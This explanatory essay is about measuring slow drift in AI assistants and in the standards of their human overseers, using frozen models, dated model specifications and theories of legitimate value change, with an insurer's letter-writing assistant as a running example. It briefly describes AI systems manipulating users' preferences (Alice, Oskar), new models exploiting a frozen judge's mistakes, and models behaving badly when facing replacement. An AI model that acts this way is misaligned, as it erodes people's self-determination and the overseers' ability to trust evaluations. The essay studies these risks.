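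A repeat can also differ from the original in ways unrelated to AI. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that one person who rated images again after six months had become more critical. It suggests the person had learned to see finer errors, but notes that the second round was shorter, which may have allowed more care.

No AI developer or evaluator is well known for running a long-term panel of unexposed people. Companies publish little about how they recruit and retest their raters, so some may run one privately. Some of OpenAI's expert testers doubted the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they are a different kind of safeguard, because people who test AI models for a living are among the most exposed.

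## Frozen models and written specifications as baselines

Even a panel of people who avoid AI can drift as they get used to smoother letters, but a saved model and a dated document stay the same. The insurer could keep a copy of the assistant it used two years ago and the letter guidelines its claims team followed at the time.

### Running an old model beside a new one

A frozen checkpoint behaves today as it did when the developer saved it, apart from random variation. The insurer could use one to test whether its assistant has changed:

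1. Save the old version with its system prompt, settings and tools.
2. Choose 500 past claims and use the same ones in every test.
3. Have the old and new versions write a letter for each claim.
4. Count how many letters from each version mention a clause that might support the opposite decision.
5. Run the old version a second time to see how much its own letters vary by chance.

Both versions receive the same claims, so a difference between their letters cannot come from a change in customers or policies. If the insurer instead compared this month's letters with old ones from its files, such a change could explain the difference.

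Comparing the latest version with a frozen one also makes slow drift easier to see. Suppose the original assistant mentions such a clause in 60 per cent of letters, and each monthly update lowers the figure by one percentage point. With 500 claims, the margin of error is about 6 points, so comparing each version with the one before it would almost never reveal a one-point change. After two years, comparing the newest version with the original would show a fall from 60 to 36 per cent.

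A product's name is not enough to identify a frozen model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 change to GPT-5.5 Instant's style that left the name the same. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, "Extended", which took more than three weeks to restore. Someone who used the model as a baseline in those weeks could have mistaken the effect of the shorter reasoning time for a change in the model.

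At OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe gave 596 short conversations to six models and measured how often the answers complied with the company's Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, o3 in 80 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

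Using one grader throughout prevents a change of grader from being mistaken for a change in the models. But this grader also graded its own answers, which received the highest marks. Those answers may have been the best, or the grader may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, partly because the conversations are simple and do not reflect how often each situation occurs in real use.

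Developers also compare models in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new releases. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that the model behaved more safely in higher-risk situations than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Comparing each new model with recent ones can still miss slow drift.

### An old model as judge

Counting only works for faults that someone has thought to count. To find out whether the letters have become less fair, the insurer could ask the old model to grade letters from both versions, and ask the current model to do the same. The average scores out of 10 might be:

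| | Letters from the old version | Letters from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old model as judge | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Current model as judge | 7.0 | 8.0 |

An insurer that used only the current model as a judge would conclude that the letters had improved by a point, but the old model scores the new letters 1.5 points lower than the earlier ones. The table doesn't show which model's standard is better, and each model may give higher scores to letters in its own style.

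The insurer can help rule out that explanation by editing letters that people wrote before it had the assistant. It removes a clause that would help the customer and has both models grade each letter with and without the clause. If the old model deducts two points for the omission and the current model deducts half a point, the current model is more tolerant of that fault.

A frozen reward model is a more direct record of people's old standards, because developers trained it on the choices raters made at the time. If a vendor's raters had come to prefer smooth letters, and the vendor had kept its reward models from before and after that shift, it could have both models score the same pair of letters and see the change without relying on anyone's memory.

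A frozen judge keeps any faults it started with. If its training rewarded flattery, it will keep giving flattering letters high marks. It may also have to grade tasks that did not exist when the developer trained it. A judge from two years ago may mark down a correct letter because its training predates a new law, or may be unable to follow the records of an agent that now handles the whole claim.

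A frozen judge can also become less useful as a test if the vendor trains new versions to score well with it, because those versions may learn to exploit its mistakes. Keeping part of the training target fixed can limit drift, but the vendor should check the results with a different frozen judge.

The people who read the judge's scores may also have drifted. A team leader who now prefers smooth letters may see the fall of 1.5 points and conclude that the old model is out of date, which is sometimes true. The insurer could decide at the start how large a fall will delay an update. The threshold for a warning would then reflect people's original standard, unless their successors change the rule.

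### Access to retired models

Many models do not stay available long enough for a two-year comparison. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the company plans to remove it from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months later. Developers can sometimes keep using a model after it is retired from ChatGPT. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, unchanged at the time.

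Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all the company's publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is that researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. The other reasons are that some users value a particular model, some models behave badly when they face replacement, and models might have welfare.

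Keeping a model's weights does not give outsiders access to the model. Anthropic still retires old models because, it says, the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026, and it was the first to go through the full retirement process. In *Model deprecations*, the company acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and says it hopes to make past models available again. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise to keep the weights but thought that practical access to old models still needed a solution.

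Outsiders can save a model's answers while they still have access to it. Saved answers allow later comparisons on the same prompts, but they can't show how the old model would have handled a problem that nobody thought to test. An open-weight model avoids this limitation because anyone can download its parameters. An insurer that used one could keep its own copy instead of depending on the vendor.

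### Text from before ChatGPT

Text written before November 2022 is another baseline that exposure to ChatGPT can't have changed, which is why the insurer's old letters are useful in the editing test. They also show how often its staff used to mention doubtful clauses, although they reflect older policies and the habits of the people who worked there then.

The insurer could use a model trained only on such an archive to ask new questions about old writing habits. Since a base model predicts text, the insurer could give it the opening of a letter that refuses a claim, and compare the probability that the next sentence mentions an exception with the probability that the letter just ends politely. If a model of the same design trained on recent text gave the exception a much lower probability, that would suggest writing habits had changed, though it would not show that the old habit was better.

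Using such a model as a judge is harder. A base model needs fine-tuning before it reliably grades letters. If people or AI systems write the fine-tuning examples today, they may reintroduce current standards. The insurer could instead use pre-2022 decisions about customer complaints, if it has enough of them.

The archive's dates also have to be right. People edit web pages after publication, so a page dated 2019 may contain text from 2025. Copies saved at the time are safer. Old text also preserves old prejudices along with old standards of care, so a model trained on it may sometimes give the new letters a low score because they lack those prejudices.

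### Written specifications

A frozen model preserves what an AI used to do, including its mistakes. A specification records what its developer wanted it to do. Three large companies have published one:

- OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI put the document into the public domain and said it would regularly publish new versions in a public repository.
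- Anthropic replaced a 2023 list of principles with a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic also uses the document to produce training data and rank answers, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.
- Microsoft released a 37-page draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is meant to guide model development from 2027.

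Microsoft's draft could be a useful baseline because it is older than the models it is meant to guide. If Microsoft later changes the code to fit what those models do, outsiders can compare the new version with the draft. Developers in other countries have also begun to publish such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them.

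### What outsiders can check in a dated text

Dated versions of a specification let readers trace what changed, as OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 shows. In September 2025, OpenAI had added a principle for AI agents called "Control and communicate side effects". Under this principle, agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found that OpenAI had moved the principle from root level to user level. An explicit instruction from a user can now override the principle, which neither users nor developers could do before.

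In its release note, OpenAI said only that the revision "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects", but its more detailed changelog mentioned the new level. Because both versions of the Spec are public, outsiders can establish what changed and when, and read the principle in context. The new Spec also contains a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, so the revision did not loosen all the guidance on side effects.

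Outsiders can also dispute a developer's description of a change. OpenAI said it had retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that the retired guidance included the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Without the earlier text, readers would have had only OpenAI's description.

The texts do not show whether any model behaves differently. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a developer could respond to public criticism by changing its specification but not its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. To find out what the change on side effects means in practice, someone would have to give models from before and after the revision the same tasks, with a user who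 explicitly permits irreversible actions.

Chan wants developers to publish test results for every behaviour in their specifications, or explain why they have none. The system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, covers actions that destroy data, but does not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan also warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve.

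### How the text moves towards the model

A model's score for compliance with its specification can rise because either the model or the specification has changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec.

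Changing the Spec is often reasonable. A rule may turn out to be badly written, and OpenAI removed guidance in August 2026 because newer models no longer needed it. But a document that follows the models this closely is a weak guard against slow change. If OpenAI settled many small conflicts by editing the Spec, each model could comply well with the current version while moving far from the original version.

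Guo and Wolfe's comparison can't rule this out, because they scored all six models against a recent Spec, which included some standards that OpenAI adopted after training the older models. OpenAI thinks this affected the scores only slightly and that the improvement is mostly real. That is plausible, since the later models also did better at basic tasks such as following instructions. Scoring the newest models against the earliest Spec would show more about drift.

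People whose standards have changed can also revise the text. In one project, OpenAI had participants rank four answers to each of several prompts and explain their choices, then turned their responses into proposed changes to the Spec. This public input influenced the September 2025 revision. The process gives people outside the company a say, but if years of using ChatGPT have changed what participants like, their rankings can carry that change into the document OpenAI uses to judge ChatGPT.

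Some revisions make a standard stricter. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the AI. OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". That is true of changes to the wording, but people can also change how they apply a rule without editing it.

### How a fixed text changes in use

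Suppose the insurer's guidelines require the claims team to mention "anything that could matter to the customer". As the team gets used to shorter letters, fewer clauses seem to matter. The team leader can sincerely follow the guidelines and still approve letters that would have seemed to break them two years earlier.

More precise rules leave less room for this. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test conversations, a model is told to reply only with a single haiku, and then a user asks for three. Anyone can tell whether the model obeyed, however much their tastes have changed. "Act with care", one of the five values in the new Model Spec, leaves much more to the reader's judgment. Claude's constitution also consists mostly of broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

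Developers have good reasons to prefer broad standards, since nobody can write a rule for every situation and a rule that suits one case may do harm in another. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A drawback of relying on judgment is that it can drift while the text of the specification stays the same.

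Worked examples can help make a broad standard more specific. The Model Spec explains what it means not to judge users with the example of a request for a tobacco company's business plan. A compliant answer helps with the plan, while a non-compliant one begins by demanding an ethical justification. Such examples are most useful when they settle a hard case. Mowshowitz complains that many of those in the October 2026 revision have obvious answers, which makes them less useful for deciding difficult cases and probably for detecting drift.

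AI models increasingly help interpret these texts. GPT-5 and other models helped write the prompts for Guo and Wolfe's tests and the short notes explaining what counts as compliance. Researchers reviewed every prompt and note, and labelled sample answers themselves. When the grader disagreed with a human label, they checked whether the note, the grader or the human was wrong. This check is sensible because people make mistakes, but it also means the model's interpretation could change the human one. Keeping the original labels would let OpenAI check later whether corrections tended to go in one direction.

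Even critics use models in this way. Mowshowitz asked Claude Opus about the change to the side-effects rule and reports its answer that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That answer may be right, but if the people who write, apply and criticise specifications all consult similar models, an error in how those models interpret a specification could be mistaken for a consensus.

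The loop may be tighter in training. Claude has to interpret the principles in its constitution when it uses them to criticise its own answers. If it reads "honest" a little too loosely, it may leave some misleading answers uncorrected, and the next model would learn from those even though the constitution had not changed.

### Original and evolving meaning

Lawyers have long argued about the same problem. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that needs something like case law to settle difficult cases. The US Constitution's Eighth Amendment, in force since 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1989 the Supreme Court decided that this allowed states to execute people for murders they had committed at 16 or 17. In 2005 it decided that the same, unchanged text prohibited those executions.

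The majority in 2005 relied on the 1958 principle that the amendment draws its meaning from society's "evolving standards of decency". It counted 30 states that did not allow such executions and used its own judgment. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, objecting to the idea that the Constitution's meaning had changed in 15 years. Originalists like Scalia believe that a constitution's words keep the meaning they had when adopted, and that people who want a different rule should amend the text.

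Defenders of evolving meaning reply that the drafters chose the general word "cruel", and that later generations must apply it using what they have learned. The Eighth Amendment might permit punishments that almost everyone now rejects, such as flogging, if it were read by the expectations of 1791. Some originalists avoid this by separating what a word meant from what people at the time expected it to cover. On their view, "cruel" can keep its meaning while people discover that more punishments are cruel.

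The original reading is clearly better for detecting drift. Someone who interprets "cruel" by today's standards can't use the word to find out whether those standards have changed. The same is true of a claims team that interprets "anything that could matter to the customer" by its current sense of what matters. The insurer can measure drift against the original reading without settling whether that reading deserves any authority, and can still use the evolving one to decide which letters to send.

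Finding out how a specification was originally read takes evidence. Courts publish their decisions with reasons, so anyone can date the change between 1989 and 2005 and read the arguments on both sides. AI models and graders apply specifications to huge numbers of answers without leaving a comparable public record. The insurer could keep its own record of, say, 100 borderline letters, with the team's decisions and reasons from the year it wrote the guidelines. If today's team or a new AI grader decides many of them differently, the meaning of the guidelines has changed.

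The two kinds of text also differ in how easily people can amend them. Amending the US Constitution requires approval from three-quarters of the states, so disputes tend to be about interpretation. OpenAI can revise its Spec at any time, and its release notes list five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026. Anyone looking for drift in the Spec therefore has to track both its wording and its use.

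### Combining old models and old texts

A frozen model can reveal changes that nobody thought to write a rule about. Suppose the new assistant has started to put the customer's right to appeal at the end of each letter, and no guideline covers where it belongs. Running the frozen and new versions on the same claims would expose the change. But if neither version mentions the right to appeal, the comparison shows no difference, and only a guideline that requires it would reveal the fault.

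The insurer can use both baselines at once by scoring the old and new assistants against the old and new guidelines. One frozen grader should do all the scoring, after the insurer has checked it against the borderline letters. The share of letters that comply might be:

| | Guidelines from two years ago | Current guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant from two years ago | 85% | 70% |
| Current assistant | 65% | 90% |

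If the insurer checks each assistant only against the guidelines of its own time, compliance rises from 85 to 90 per cent. If it checks both assistants against the current guidelines, compliance rises from 70 to 90 per cent. Compliance falls, from 85 to 65 per cent, only if it checks both against the old guidelines, because the assistant and the guidelines have changed together. The insurer can then look at the letters that pass under one set of guidelines and fail under the other, and ask people, including some with little exposure to AI, whether the change was an improvement.

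Outsiders can often complete only part of such a table for commercial models. They can read OpenAI's old specifications but can run its old models only while the company offers access. Anthropic has promised to keep its old models, but once it retires one, its own staff, who work with Claude every day, are best placed to run the comparison.

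## Telling harmful drift from legitimate change of values

Old models and old guidelines can show that a team's standard has moved, but not whether the move was for the worse. Imagine two claims handlers at different insurers. Ines distrusts customers whose letters are full of spelling mistakes, and asks her AI assistant how often they cheat. It shows her figures suggesting that they cheat no more than anyone else. She checks fifty old claims herself and drops her suspicion. Oskar initially treats these customers like everyone else, but his assistant keeps marking their claims for extra checks. At first he removes the marks, though he has to fill in a form each time. After a year he leaves them in place and says that such people need watching.

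On a fixed test that scores suspicion from 0 to 10, Ines might go from 7 to 2 and Oskar from 2 to 7, a change of 5 points each. Most people would call Ines's change an improvement and Oskar's a corruption, but they would have to rely on their own view of prejudice. The case of the shorter letters is harder because reasonable people disagree about which standard is better, and the people best placed to judge may have drifted themselves.

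### The value change problem

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that human values are malleable. People replace values, as when someone gives up meat after coming to believe that animals matter morally. They also add new values and refine old ones. For example, someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things may later decide that it also rules out other kinds of deception. Ammann's main argument is that nobody starts life with a view on everything they will meet. People have to form values about really new things when they meet them, and those values could have turned out differently.

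Changes in an overseer's shallow values can affect oversight even if, as one objection holds, the fundamental values that those values serve stay fixed. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box once the chocolates in it are gone still likes chocolates. Similarly, a team leader may value fairness as much as ever but change their idea of what a fair letter looks like, and so approve different letters.

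*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Ammann, argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect both. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

An AI can prevent legitimate change by applying people's stated criteria too faithfully. A recruiter who reads an unusual application may realise that the company wants something it never thought to list. An AI that scores applications against the existing list gives the company fewer chances to find out what the list lacks. The developers Shankar and colleagues watched refined their criteria after seeing unexpected mistakes, whereas a grader with fixed criteria would have kept using the original ones. Similarly, an insurer that checks letters only for certain clauses may never ask whether customers understand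 them.

### Self-determination as a test

Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change came about, which avoids having to decide first whose values are right. Three people in the essays come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case.

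The proposed difference is self-determination, the extent to which a person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could stop whenever he liked, while Elsa hardly could. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company's commercial interests influenced what the system recommended, and such systems can encourage compulsive use.

By this test Ines's change is legitimate, since she asked the question, checked the answer and could have kept her old view. Oskar's is not, because he never chose to reconsider and had to fill out a form each time he resisted. Ines's change would also fail the test if an assistant had worn her down until she gave up her prejudice. Losing the prejudice would be welcome, but the same process could just as easily have removed a sound judgment.

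Critics point out that people who join a new social group usually absorb its values without deciding to, and that few of us object to this. Ammann allows that legitimacy can come in degrees, but many ordinary changes of values would still fail a strict version of the test.

Cases involving consent are harder. An antidepressant can change what someone cares about, which seems fine if they chose to take it, but less so if it has a drastic effect they didn't know was possible. Or suppose someone is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them 1 per cent more like a mass murderer, and each pill makes the next easier to accept. Every step is voluntary, yet the person who took the first pill would be horrified by the eventual result. They could sign a contract that forbids further pills, but it would bind a later self who rejects it. An overseer who approves a series of letters, each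 slightly worse than the last, is in a similar position.

The test also rejects some changes that nearly everyone would welcome. A button that instantly made the whole world peaceful would fail it, because nobody could back out. Ammann accepts this drawback, arguing that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

A deeper difficulty is that people direct their own development using values that others have already influenced. Political leaders stir up nationalism, and employers benefit when staff value professional success. Ammann agrees that nobody can judge changes in values from outside their own history.

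These objections show that self-determination is not a complete theory of good change, but it is still useful for examining an AI's influence. It depends on things researchers can find out, such as whether people knew about the influence, what they stood to lose by refusing it and whether they could go back. Slow drift will often fail the test because people can't redirect a change they haven't noticed. Most users of the biased writing tool, for example, denied that it had affected their thinking.

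### The earlier self and the later self

One could ask the person whether they approve of the change instead of examining the process that led to it. The answer depends on which version of the person one asks and how much that version knows. Reflective endorsement here means approval that someone gives after learning how the change came about and thinking it over.

| Standard | Ines's change | Oskar's change | Main weakness |
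|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self approves | Fails | Fails | Blocks learning |
| Later self approves | Passes | Passes | Rewards successful manipulation |
| Both approve | Fails | Fails | Allows few real changes |
| Reflective endorsement | Probably passes | Probably fails | The influence may also affect the reflection |
| Good process | Passes | Fails | Can reject good changes and allow bad ones |

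The first three rows are informal versions of objectives that Carroll and colleagues analysed mathematically, and none of them distinguishes Ines from Oskar.

The two selves can disagree even when neither is prejudiced or misinformed. Parfit (1984) describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons*. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, although he never came to think that poetry mattered less. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about Parfit's case for dismissing desires that people no longer care about.

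Suppose the younger and older Parfit each had an AI assistant loyal to him alone. The younger man's assistant would urge the older man to write poetry, while the older man's would let him give it up. Each Parfit could condemn what the other's assistant did. The conflict is sharper in Carroll and colleagues' adaptation, where Derek would hate the poet's life he once longed for. More facts would not settle it, because the two selves don't disagree about any.

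Parfit thinks that people who change their minds about what is worthwhile can usually ignore the desires they have given up. He makes an exception for corruption, and remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. In general, he sees no more reason to assume that people grow wiser than that they grow less wise.

Parfit also discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value wealth and security in twenty years. Parfit argues that people have to act on the values they now think best justified, so it would be irrational for the young man to give his future values equal weight while he believes them worthless.

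That conclusion is a problem for oversight, because a team leader who has drifted also acts on the values they now think best justified. Parfit considers a sceptic who asks why anyone should assume that they are more likely to be right now than at other times. If the objection works, it supports giving weight to everyone who is equally likely to be right, not just to one's own past and future selves. A claims team that doubts its current standard would then have reason to consult customers and an ombudsman as well as its own old decisions.

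### Why later approval is weak evidence

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. Her satisfaction is sincere, but it is also what the assistant was trained to produce.

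Approval is evidence of a good change only if people give it more often after good changes than after bad ones. Suppose half of all changes are legitimate, and 90 per cent of people who have undergone a legitimate change approve of it. If 80 per cent of people whom an AI has worn down also approve, hearing that someone approves raises the chance that their change was legitimate only from 50 to 53 per cent:

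0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53.

If only 30 per cent of worn-down people still approve of the change after learning how it came about, approval raises the chance that the change was legitimate to 75 per cent. Telling people about the influence can therefore make their answers more informative, if they can still judge that influence.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rated risky conversations highly. They also found that a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes favoured answers that risked distorting people's judgment. But they acknowledge that people may want to defer to an AI, and that deferring isn't always harmful. They regard values as something people have to discover for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgment can disempower someone even if it is trying to help.

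*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more an AI system influences what people want, the greater the need for safeguards: disclosure, reflective endorsement, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and independent measures of well-being. For Alice, a blood test would be more informative than asking her again how satisfied she is.

### Governing the path of preferences

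*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern the path that people's preferences take. An AI would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

| Limit | What someone would measure | Example in the claims team |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values | The leader values fairness but approves letters that seem unfair |
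| Reflective endorsement | How far the person, looking back, would have preferred a different course | The leader regrets having relied on the assistant |
| Bounded influence | How far preferences have moved from where a reference system would have left them | The team's standard differs from that of handlers without AI |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs behind a preference | The leader wrongly thinks that customers never use the omitted clauses |
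| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control over the future the person keeps | The team can still write letters without the assistant |

Some of these limits, used alone, would miss drift. A leader who stopped valuing fairness would no longer feel conflicted about unfair letters, and so would become more coherent. The paper measures reflective endorsement by the person's final preferences, which the AI may have changed.

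Bounded influence is more promising because it uses an outside comparison: the distance between the preferences people are expected to have with the AI and those they would be expected to have under the reference system. One rule caps this distance at every moment, and another caps its sum over time.

The paper describes the first cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far people have moved, which is better for catching slow drift. In the earlier example, the team leader never objects to an assistant that drifts 0.8 points a month. The leader's standard never moves faster than that, so it would never exceed a speed limit of 1 point a month. But if handlers without AI stay at 0, the leader's standard passes a 10-point cap on distance after about 21 months.

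The same cap could stop an assistant from helping Ines. If the cap were 3 points of influence, an assistant that argued her out of 5 points of prejudice would exceed it. *Constructive Alignment* recognises that comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is not enough where their existing preferences lead to discrimination, addiction or violence. It suggests that the right comparison varies, and that in education it might be with a human tutor. For Ines, it might be with a well-informed colleague.

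Someone therefore has to choose the comparison, the way of measuring distance and the size of each limit. *Constructive Alignment* treats these choices as open questions that involve both moral and technical commitments. A developer that sets its own limits has an interest in making them generous. Asking the public would help, but it wouldn't produce an agreed neutral point. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction, with some complaining of Western viewpoints and others of "woke" ones.

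### The case against fixed targets

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns of the opposite danger, that AI will hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. In its mathematical model, V is a person's values, M is their assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that best fits current social conditions. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, they change as follows:

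rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them, w is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If social conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind those conditions by v(α + λ)/(λw), and the distance between person and assistant settles at v/λ.

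With two of the paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, these formulas give:

| Assistant's pull (α) | How far the person is behind social conditions | How far the assistant is behind the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

The distance between user and assistant is the same in every row, so checking only how well the assistant matched its user would not show whether it was holding the user back.

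The problem grows if institutions follow public opinion, because people who change slowly then slow the institutions too. The paper calls this double stagnation. If institutions close 5 per cent of the gap between them and public opinion at each step, an assistant with a pull of 0.5 slows social change from a half to a seventh of the pace that outside pressures alone would produce.

A faster-learning assistant would help, since raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the longest lag in the table from 120 steps to 30. But an assistant that copies its user's values this quickly will also copy any harmful drift. Another proposal, adaptive alignment, weakens the assistant's pull when the person's values fit badly with current conditions. Developers would have to estimate that fit from indirect signals, and whoever chose the signals would strongly influence which values counted as out of date.

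The model also assumes that social conditions push values in the right direction. If the whole insurance industry moved towards less fair letters, a handler who kept the old standard would count as badly adapted. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish useful from harmful drift, and that holding on to old values might protect people when, for example, human rights are being eroded.

### Whether to hold AI to present values

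One reason to fear anchoring is that an AI holding Americans to the opinions common in 1800 would have helped preserve slavery. There is little reason to think that today's values are free of comparable mistakes. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, go further and argue that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it. They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead.

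The philosopher Richard Pettigrew holds that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. By that standard, an assistant that learns only from someone's history ignores the values they may later hold. It may also discourage experiences such as parenthood, which can change people's values in ways they could not have imagined.

Supporters of anchoring can reply that people can only act on the standard they hold. They can also argue that if commercial training and easily produced persuasion are pushing people's values, letting those values move freely doesn't leave the result to people's own reflection. Once everyone has adopted a worse standard, nobody may want the old one back. But an anchor has the same weakness, since people it holds to a mistaken value may never ask to remove it.

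Much of the disagreement comes from treating all values alike. Developers could hold AI firmly to present rules about how it may influence people, such as not deceiving them or making it hard for them to refuse, while leaving people freer to change their views on what makes a good letter. These rules could also be mistaken, but under them Ines could still have changed her mind, and Oskar would have found it easier to keep his view. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI can find acceptable compromises, because people help one another through changes of mind without a theory that settles every case.

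The reasons people give for a change in their values can also help separate good changes from bad ones. Ines can point to fifty claims that anyone can read, while Oskar can only say that certain customers need watching. But an AI could supply him with plausible reasons, so someone other than Oskar and his assistant would have to check them.
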